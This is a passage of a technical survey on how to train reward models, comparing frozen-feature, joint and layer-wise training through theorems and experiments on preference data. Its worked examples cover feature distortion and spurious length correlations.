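A plateau can also come before the useful part of training. In *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Wang (2026) study standard gradient descent on a fixed data set, with n/d approaching a constant δ. They keep the readout fixed, so this is not joint training, but the result is relevant to deciding when to freeze the features.

Montanari and Wang divide the hidden directions into easy and hard ones. A direction is easy if some transformation of the label has a linear trend along it, possibly after taking the other directions into account. If the label is a generic symmetric function of two projections z₁ and z₂, then z₁ + z₂ is easy and z₁ − z₂ is hard, because swapping the projections flips the sign of z₁ − z₂ without changing the label. A network can learn easy directions within a fixed number of steps, but they prove that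 it cannot learn hard ones in that time. The single direction in the running example is hard because its link is even.

A hard direction becomes learnable when the loss surface starts to curve downwards along it, which means that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector is aligned with that direction. This happens when δ, the number of samples divided by the dimension d, exceeds a threshold that depends on the loss, the activation, the width and the initialization. The threshold is about 6 for the link u² without noise, a single unit with a smooth version of the ReLU, and the Huber loss. The best known spectral algorithms need only δ above 0.5. At d = 1,000, these thresholds correspond to 6,000 and 500 samples, though both are usually described as "about d samples". In simulations with d between 1,000 and 4,000, the success rate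 rose near the predicted threshold.

In one run with d = 5,000 and δ = 17.5, the training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed near its initial value. The unit turned towards the hidden direction only later, and then the test loss dropped. Freezing the features during the plateau would have kept useless ones. The delay grows as δ approaches the threshold. The proof covers the curvature of the loss after a fixed number of steps. Montanari and Wang have only a heuristic argument, supported by simulations, that this curvature determines what training learns later.

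### The case against freezing

In a deep network, the first features to emerge may be slightly wrong, and later layers may be needed to correct them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, illustrate this with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)².

The ideal lower layers compute x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, which the next layer can combine with x₃² and square. But if the developer trains the lower layers alone, they fit the best polynomial of degree four to the whole target, which might be (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴. This feature wrongly includes x₃. If the developer then freezes it, every later layer receives the mistake as part of its input. If all layers keep training, the next layer learns the squared term, which removes that term from the error the lower layers are fitting, and x₃ disappears from the feature.

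Their main theorem covers networks with L layers and quadratic activations, where L may grow very slowly with d. A variant of SGD learns such targets to any accuracy ε, using samples and running time polynomial in d/ε. Kernel methods and two-layer networks with activations of limited degree need resources that grow faster than any polynomial. The proof requires each layer to contribute much less to the target than the one before. If the contributions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the squared error in the first layer's features is of order 0.1² = 0.01 after that layer trains alone, and falls to order 0.0001 once the second layer has trained with it.

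The algorithm in the theorem adds layers one at a time but keeps the earlier ones trainable, so the objection is to freezing the earlier layers, not to training in stages. Allen-Zhu and Li say they do not believe layer-wise training can succeed on these targets in polynomial time. They support this with the example and with experiments, but do not prove it.

In one experiment, researchers trained only the first ℓ convolutional layers of a 34-layer image network, froze some or all of those layers, and then trained the rest of the network. The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes.

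| Layers trained first (ℓ) | All ℓ frozen | Last 4 of them trainable | Last 8 of them trainable | All layers trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | – | – | 79.7% |
| 5 | 72.7% | 79.9% | – | 79.6% |
| 9 | 69.8% | 76.2% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| 13 | 72.1% | 75.2% | 78.3% | 79.4% |
| 21 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.1% |

Freezing the first layer barely reduces performance, but freezing nine layers reduces it by 9.5 percentage points, and retraining eight of those nine reverses the whole drop. Joint training makes only small corrections, with an average correlation between 0.93 and 0.97 between a unit's weights before and after. An error of this size would still matter in the running example, where units that share a direction with overlap 0.95 explain only 66% of the reward's variance.

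These results are for image classification, and the frozen layers had been trained from scratch as part of a shallower network. A language model's body has already been trained as a whole on a different task, so the size of the loss may be different in reward models.

Daniely (2026) regards layer-wise training as a limitation, even though *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* gives a strong result for it. The paper considers data with many labels per input, arranged in a hierarchy that the algorithm does not know. An image might have labels for dark regions and curves, then for wheels and windows, and finally for cars. Each label is a simple function of the input or of simpler labels. SGD trains a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, one layer at a time and freezes each layer after training it. The network learns all the labels with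 polynomially many samples.

Daniely's network uses later layers to correct imperfect features, without retraining the earlier layers. Once the network predicts a label correctly, later layers can move the prediction closer to the label's exact value. The proof does this with the polynomial 1.5t − 0.5t³, which moves an output of 0.5 to 0.69, then to 0.87, and eventually toward 1. This works because the training data contain the correct value of every intermediate label, whereas a preference pair contains only the final choice. A developer training a reward model this way would also have to collect labels for properties such as accuracy or politeness.

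Daniely gives two reasons, without a formal proof, for expecting joint training to be better. It is the standard method in practice, and it makes better use of data because higher layers can start using a feature as soon as it is good enough, rather than only after further marginal improvements.

### What two stages offer in return

These objections are weaker for the shallow problems that the theory of reward models studies. With one hidden direction, the average gradient of every unit points along θ, whatever the degree of the signal. The units have no second relevant direction to mix in, so they need time and samples but no correction from the layer above. Two-stage training already learns polynomial single-index targets with d samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors, so joint training could improve only those factors. Zhang and colleagues point out that their two-stage analysis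 covers all of training, from random weights to a small test error, for several hidden directions, whereas Montanari and Wang's analysis gives sharper constants but establishes only weak recovery of the first hard direction.

A developer can also check each stage separately. The hidden direction θ is unknown, but the developer can compute the inner products between the units' directions. These are about 0.03 in size for random directions at d = 1,000, and about 0.25 for units that have an overlap of 0.5 with θ and independent errors. Agreement between units doesn't prove success, because a single giant step can align them all with noise. The developer should therefore fit a readout on the trained directions using fresh comparisons, and check whether it predicts better than a readout fitted on the initial directions.

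In the second stage, a small gradient guarantees that the objective is close to its minimum for the given features. Daniely's proof uses a standard fact about strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction. Where the gradient of such a function has length ε, its value is within ε²/(2μ) of the minimum. The penalty λ‖a‖² makes μ at least 2λ, for both the Bradley-Terry loss and squared error. With λ = 0.001 and a gradient of length 0.001, the output layer's objective is within 0.00025 of its minimum. Joint training lacks this guarantee, because a small gradient may only mean that the units have not yet left their starting region.

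### How the guarantees compare

The table sets the main results for two-stage, joint and layer-wise training side by side.

| Analysis | Training | Samples | Main assumptions | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higuchi and colleagues | Directions, then readout | About d for the directions, plus a second set for the readout | Gaussian inputs, one direction, polynomial reward with an upper bound, numerical scores | Falls with more units, better overlaps and more samples |
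| Zhang and colleagues | Directions, then readout | About d | Gaussian inputs, polynomial of a few projections, quadratic signal in every hidden direction | Vanishes as d grows |
| Glasgow | Both layers together | About d | Boolean inputs, XOR labels, large fresh batches | Classification loss vanishes as d grows |
| Zhou and Ge | One step, convex fit, then both layers | Polynomial, not worked out | Gaussian inputs, small ReLU teacher with a quadratic signal | Any ε |
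| Montanari and Urbani | Both layers together | Proportional to N·d | Gaussian approximation, link with a linear trend | Rises again after a time of order N |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Layers added in turn, none frozen | Polynomial in d/ε | Deep quadratic target, shrinking contributions from higher layers | Any ε |
| Daniely | Layers trained in turn, then frozen | Polynomial | Correct labels at every level of a hierarchy | Any ε |

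The sample counts are no reason to prefer joint training for shallow targets. Its proven advantages are fewer units in Zhou and Ge's final stage and the correction of lower layers in Allen-Zhu and Li's deep networks.

All of these theorems use a loss on single labelled inputs, so none directly covers preference pairs. Glasgow's logistic loss comes closest. The difference r(x₁) − r(x₂) is the output of a two-layer network that reads both responses and has 2N units, in pairs that share a weight vector and have opposite coefficients. Training on the Bradley-Terry loss is therefore logistic classification with tied weights. But Glasgow's labels contain no noise, and the proof drives the loss towards zero by letting the output grow.

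With a Bradley-Terry annotator, the growth has to stop at the right size. In the XOR example with R = 1, the correct reward model still has an expected loss of 0.37 on pairs with different rewards and 0.69 on pairs with equal rewards. A proof for preference data would have to show that the readout settles at the true reward differences, because the policy depends on their size as well as on the ranking. The guarantees of Zhu and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues cover comparisons, but Zhu's assume known features and Huang's assume that training reaches the global minimum.

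## Experiments that compare the procedures

No theorem above compares the three procedures on preference pairs, so the evidence has to come from experiments. These often change more than the training procedure, such as the kind of human input or the shape of the output layer, which leaves more than one possible cause for a difference in accuracy.

### Teaching a robot its features first

The closest experimental work to two-stage training comes from robotics. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues proposed that a robot missing a feature ask a person to teach it that feature directly, instead of inferring the feature from demonstrations of the whole task. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), the same team extended the method to rewards learned from scratch.

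The experiments used a seven-joint robot arm. To teach it to keep away from a laptop, a person puts the arm above the laptop and guides it outwards. The feature's value should fall steadily along this path, called a feature trace, so any two points on the path form a comparison. A small network learns the feature from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature's value in place of the reward. The average trace had 31 points, which makes 465 comparisons. Once all the features are ready, the algorithm freezes them and fits their weights in a linear reward to one to three demonstrations of the task.

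The baseline was a network that learned the reward end to end from demonstrations alone. In the hardest task, which had three features, it received up to 30 demonstrations, while the two-stage method received up to 30 traces and 3 demonstrations. Demonstrations are longer than traces, so the baseline had about 1.7 times as many recorded positions. When an expert taught the features, the two-stage rewards were still closer to the true reward on 10,000 test positions, and the difference was statistically significant over the three tasks together. But the baseline learned a good reward when only the height above the table mattered. The two rewards differed less in the movements they produced, and this difference was significant only when the team left out the easy table task.

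The two methods in the experiment differ in their training data as well as their training procedure. A demonstration is evidence about the total reward, whereas a trace labels a single feature, much like the intermediate labels in Daniely's hierarchies. Two of the three reasons Bobu and colleagues give for the advantage concern the data: traces include positions that good demonstrations avoid, and they rank the positions along a path. The study has no control that trains one network on traces and demonstrations together. In the theory of Higuchi and colleagues, by contrast, both stages use the same kind of reward label.

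The advantage also depends on the quality of the features. Twelve people new to the method taught the same three features by dragging a simulated arm with a computer mouse. Rewards that used their features still beat the baseline when the robot lacked only one feature, but had no reliable advantage when they had to be built entirely from several of those features. The second test put the novices at a disadvantage, because the baseline learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

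The team also tried readout-only training, fitting a linear reward on up to ten frozen random networks. This did consistently worse than the end-to-end baseline. But ten random features are too few for a fair test, so the result is little evidence about how a random feature model with thousands would perform.

### Features from driving choices

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used real preference pairs, collected by asking 15 licensed drivers to choose between simulated manoeuvres. Each driver answered 100 questions that an algorithm had selected for them and 75 that were the same for everyone. The team started with a linear reward on four hand-coded features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They then added a fifth feature, the output of a small network with 100 hidden units, and trained it on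 70 of each driver's choices.

The network and the reward weights minimise the same loss, so this is joint training, although the weights change only once every 20 passes through the data. Katz and colleagues report that these infrequent updates improved learning. This agrees with the calculation in the previous section, where a fast readout slowed feature learning. Their simpler explanation is that they had already estimated the weights of the hand-coded features from the driver's answers.

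The fifth feature raised test accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by between 2% and 21%. The exception was the driver whose choices the hand-coded features already predicted best. The smallest gains amount to one or two answers out of 75. But if the feature were useless and each driver's accuracy were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability that 14 or more drivers would improve is 0.0005.

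The experiment compares readout-only training on four features with joint training on five. The gain shows that the four features were inadequate, but two-stage training with five features might have done equally well. The learned feature also responds to speed, heading and the distance to the other car, so it may have done more to reshape the existing features than to add a new property. Joint training also gave results that varied between runs. The team ran it 40 times per driver and kept the five networks that did best on 30 validation answers, whereas fitting weights to the hand-coded features gave the same result every time.

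### Comparing sources of features

Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, vary the features and keep the second stage fixed. Their robot finds lost items and uses videos, sounds and head movements to signal what it is doing. In the first part, 25 people designed these signals by browsing about 100 options at a time. Training pulls together the features of the options a person tried and pushes them away from those of the options the person ignored. In the second part, 42 other people ranked signals, and the team fitted a separate reward for each person on the frozen features.

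For linear rewards, the measure of success is the cosine between the fitted weight vector and the feature vector of the person's favourite signal, averaged over the course of 100 comparisons. The table gives results for 128-coordinate features. An autoencoder learns to compress a signal and reconstruct it, and a variational autoencoder also pushes the features towards a standard normal distribution.

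| Source of the frozen features | Videos | Sounds | Head movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0.004 | 0.000 | 0.272 |
| Large pretrained network | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.055 |
| Autoencoder | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.154 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.033 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Browsing data | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.217 |
| Browsing data and autoencoder | 0.275 | 0.140 | 0.147 |
| Browsing data and variational autoencoder | 0.147 | 0.175 | 0.377 |

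Features that used browsing data came first in 13 of 15 settings, which covered five feature vector sizes and three kinds of signal. However, the measure is open to objection. Adding the same vector to every signal's features changes the favourite's feature vector but not the fitted weights, because comparisons depend only on feature differences. Features with a large common component therefore score badly even if they rank every pair correctly. This could explain part of the pretrained networks' poor results. The measure also favours the variational autoencoder, whose features cluster around zero.

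Accuracy on held-out choices does not have this problem. Dennler and colleagues measured it using a small neural network as the reward. Browsing data combined with the ordinary autoencoder gave the best results for videos and sounds, while the random network tied with the best features for head movements. The main text describes the top performers as significantly better than the rest, but the appendix reports no significant differences for head movements. Features from other people's behaviour can therefore help a new person's readout, though not for every kind of signal. All seven sources give frozen features, so the study provides no evidence on whether joint training would do better.

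### Frozen and trained language models

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares a frozen language model with a trained one on the same preference pairs. Both start from Gemma 2B, a chat model with two billion parameters. In the frozen version, the team trains only a nonlinear output layer. In the trained version, they train a randomly initialised linear layer and the body of the network together on the Bradley-Terry loss. They train the body with LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrices and adds a trainable low-rank correction, so this joint training is more restricted than full fine-tuning.

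The table shows the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly. The Unified-Feedback pairs come from the same collection as the training data. MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment, which tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, contain different kinds of prompts and responses.

| Training pairs | Model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
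| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Trained and regularised | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Trained and regularised | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Trained and regularised | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

On familiar data, training the body helps at every dataset size, and its lead over the frozen model grows from 3.9 percentage points with 8,000 pairs to 8.3 with 400,000. The frozen model gains almost nothing from the extra data, which suggests that its features limit its performance. Another possible explanation is that its output layer did not reach its optimum, since Yang and colleagues state a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for all their models, which is low for a new output layer. But the larger dataset also gives fifty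 times as many update steps, which should have improved an unfinished fit.

On unfamiliar data, the frozen model is ahead only at 8,000 pairs and only on HHH-Alignment, by 3.7 points. The two models are level on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues interpret the HHH-Alignment lead as a sign that training damages pretrained features when data are scarce, but a lead on one of two benchmarks, reported without error bars, is weak evidence for that.

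Their own method gives better evidence. It trains the body but keeps the original layer that predicts the next word, and minimises

0.99 · (Bradley-Terry loss) + 0.01 · (text-generation loss).

The second term rewards the network for assigning a high probability to the chosen responses, which helps keep its features useful for generating text. The regularised model is the best of the three in every row of the comparison. Its nonlinear output layer does not explain its advantage over the ordinary trained model, which has a linear one. When both had linear layers and were trained on 40,000 pairs, the regularised model scored 69.5% on RewardBench and the ordinary one 64.5%. Removing the second term or raising its weight to 0.1 worsened results on unfamiliar data.

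The difference also affects the policy. The team trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a gold reward model, as in the experiments on overoptimisation described earlier. With reward models based on the seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, choosing the best of up to 405 responses raised the gold reward by about 1.5 for the regularised model and 0.5 for the ordinary one. Under reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the policies' gold reward soon began to fall with the ordinary reward models but kept rising with the regularised ones. These experiments compare two ways of training the features, so they do not show how a reward model with frozen features would perform.

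### Fitting the readout before the features

The regularised method draws on a result from *Fine-Tuning Can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022). Kumar and colleagues show, in theory and in experiments on images, that a randomly initialised output layer can distort good pretrained features during joint training. The remedy is to fit the output layer first, on frozen features, and then train the whole network.

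The distortion comes from the coupling between the layers, since the readout coefficient multiplies the gradient of the feature. A small example shows how. (The examples in the rest of this section are elementary calculations and do not come from the papers.) Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are two good properties of a response, the true reward is x₁ + x₂, and pretraining has already found the ideal feature x₁ + x₂. The reward model is

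r = a (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with w₁ = w₂ = 1 at the start.

In the training pairs, the two responses differ only in x₁, so the weight w₂ has zero gradient and stays at 1. The gradients of a and w₁ contain the same error factor, so a² − w₁² keeps its initial value if the steps are small, for both squared error and the Bradley-Terry loss. With enough data, training ends at aw₁ = 1, where all reward differences in the training pairs are correct. The model's reward for one unit of x₂ is then aw₂ = a, but the correct reward is 1.

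| Initial readout a | Final w₁ | Final reward for one unit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fitted first) | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| −2 | −0.55 | −1.82 |

When the output weight starts at −2, the model fits the training data perfectly but prefers the worse response whenever two responses differ only in x₂. Fitting the output layer first leaves no error to correct, so joint training does not change the feature. Output layers usually start with small weights, so the mild distortion in the row for 0 is more typical, but a language model has thousands of these weights and many more directions that the training pairs do not cover.

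Fitting the readout first reverses the order of two-stage training because the starting features are different. Random features have to change a lot, and fitting the readout first would slow them down, as in the previous section. Good pretrained features should change as little as possible, and starting with a well-fitted readout keeps the changes small. A developer whose pretrained features are good in some respects and poor in others has to compromise between preserving and changing them, and the text-generation loss is one way to do that. Yang and colleagues do not include the readout-first order among their baselines, so their results support Kumar and colleagues' diagnosis more than their remedy.

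### Refitting the readout after joint training

Joint training can also produce useful features but combine them badly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes keeping the jointly trained features and refitting only the output layer on balanced data, in which a misleading pattern no longer predicts the label.

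Length is a plausible example for reward models. Suppose annotators always prefer the correct response, and the network has two features. One identifies the correct response in 80% of pairs, and the other is length. The correct response is longer in 90% of training pairs, and the errors of the two features are independent. The best readout weights the correctness feature at log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 and length at log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20, so the model's ranking follows length whenever the two disagree. The model ranks 90% of the training pairs correctly, but it misranks every pair in which the shorter response is correct. A policy optimised for this reward would learn mainly to write longer answers.

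If the features are kept fixed and the readout is refit on pairs in which the correct response is equally often longer and shorter, the weight on length drops to zero and the weight on correctness stays at 1.39. The model then ranks 80% of pairs correctly whatever their lengths. Its accuracy on the original data falls by 10 percentage points, but on the pairs where the shorter response is correct it rises from 0% to 80%. Refitting takes little data when there are only a few features, but the developer has to know which pattern is misleading in order to balance the data. Refitting also cannot supply a correctness feature that joint training failed to learn.

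### Telling a bad readout from bad features

The same operation can serve as a test. The developer freezes the features of a trained reward model, refits the readout on new preference pairs, and measures the error on a further set of pairs from the same source. If the error falls, the old readout was at fault. If it stays the same, the features are the likelier cause. Both may be at fault at once, so it helps to split the error into two parts:

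old error − lowest possible error = (old error − refitted error) + (refitted error − lowest possible error).

The first bracket measures the error that refitting the readout would remove, and the second measures the error that would remain because of the features. In the running example with numerical scores, if the units share a direction with an overlap of 0.9 and the old readout explains none of the variance, refitting raises the explained share to 43%. The old readout was clearly bad, but 57% of the error remains after refitting, and no further work on the readout can remove it.

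Annotators are inconsistent, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict their labels. Yang and colleagues cite estimates that 20 to 30% of human preference labels are noise. If this noise consisted of randomly flipped labels and affected the test pairs equally, even a perfect reward model would score only 70 to 80%, and their trained models, which score 72 to 73% on familiar data, might have little left to gain. A developer can estimate the limit by collecting two independent labels per pair. If the two labels agree on 68% of pairs, the best achievable accuracy is between 68% (if annotators always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest) and 80% (if all pairs are equally difficult).

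A refit can also fail for lack of data. A linear readout on 2,048 features can typically reproduce even random choices on up to about 4,000 pairs, so an unpenalised fit on a few thousand pairs may well be worse than the old readout, however good the features are. A safer method is to penalise distance from the old readout instead of from zero and choose the penalty's strength on validation pairs, so that the refit departs from the old readout only as far as the new data support.

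A clear improvement after refitting can lead the developer to conclude wrongly that the old readout was at fault. In the length example, suppose that the old readout correctly ignores length and has a 20% error rate. If the correct response is the longer one in 90% of the new pairs, refitting cuts the error to 10% by putting weight on length. Before accepting such a result, the developer should check the new readout on pairs of similar length.

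An unchanged error is also ambiguous, because the features may contain the necessary information in a form that a linear readout cannot use. In the earlier example of a reward model with the features u and u², u completely determines the true reward. No linear combination of the two features reproduces that reward, but a small network on the same features would.

That example also shows why the choice of test pairs matters. The policy of the fitted reward model moves to large values of u², where the model ranks every pair wrongly. Suppose the developer collects new pairs from the policy and refits the readout on them. The coefficient of u² becomes negative and the error on the new pairs drops to almost nothing, so the readout again appears to be at fault. But the new readout misranks the 95% of reference pairs that the old one ranked correctly. No coefficient of u² is right in both regions,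 because the feature u⁴ is missing. A refit therefore rules out the features as the cause only if a single readout ranks both the reference pairs and the policy's pairs correctly.
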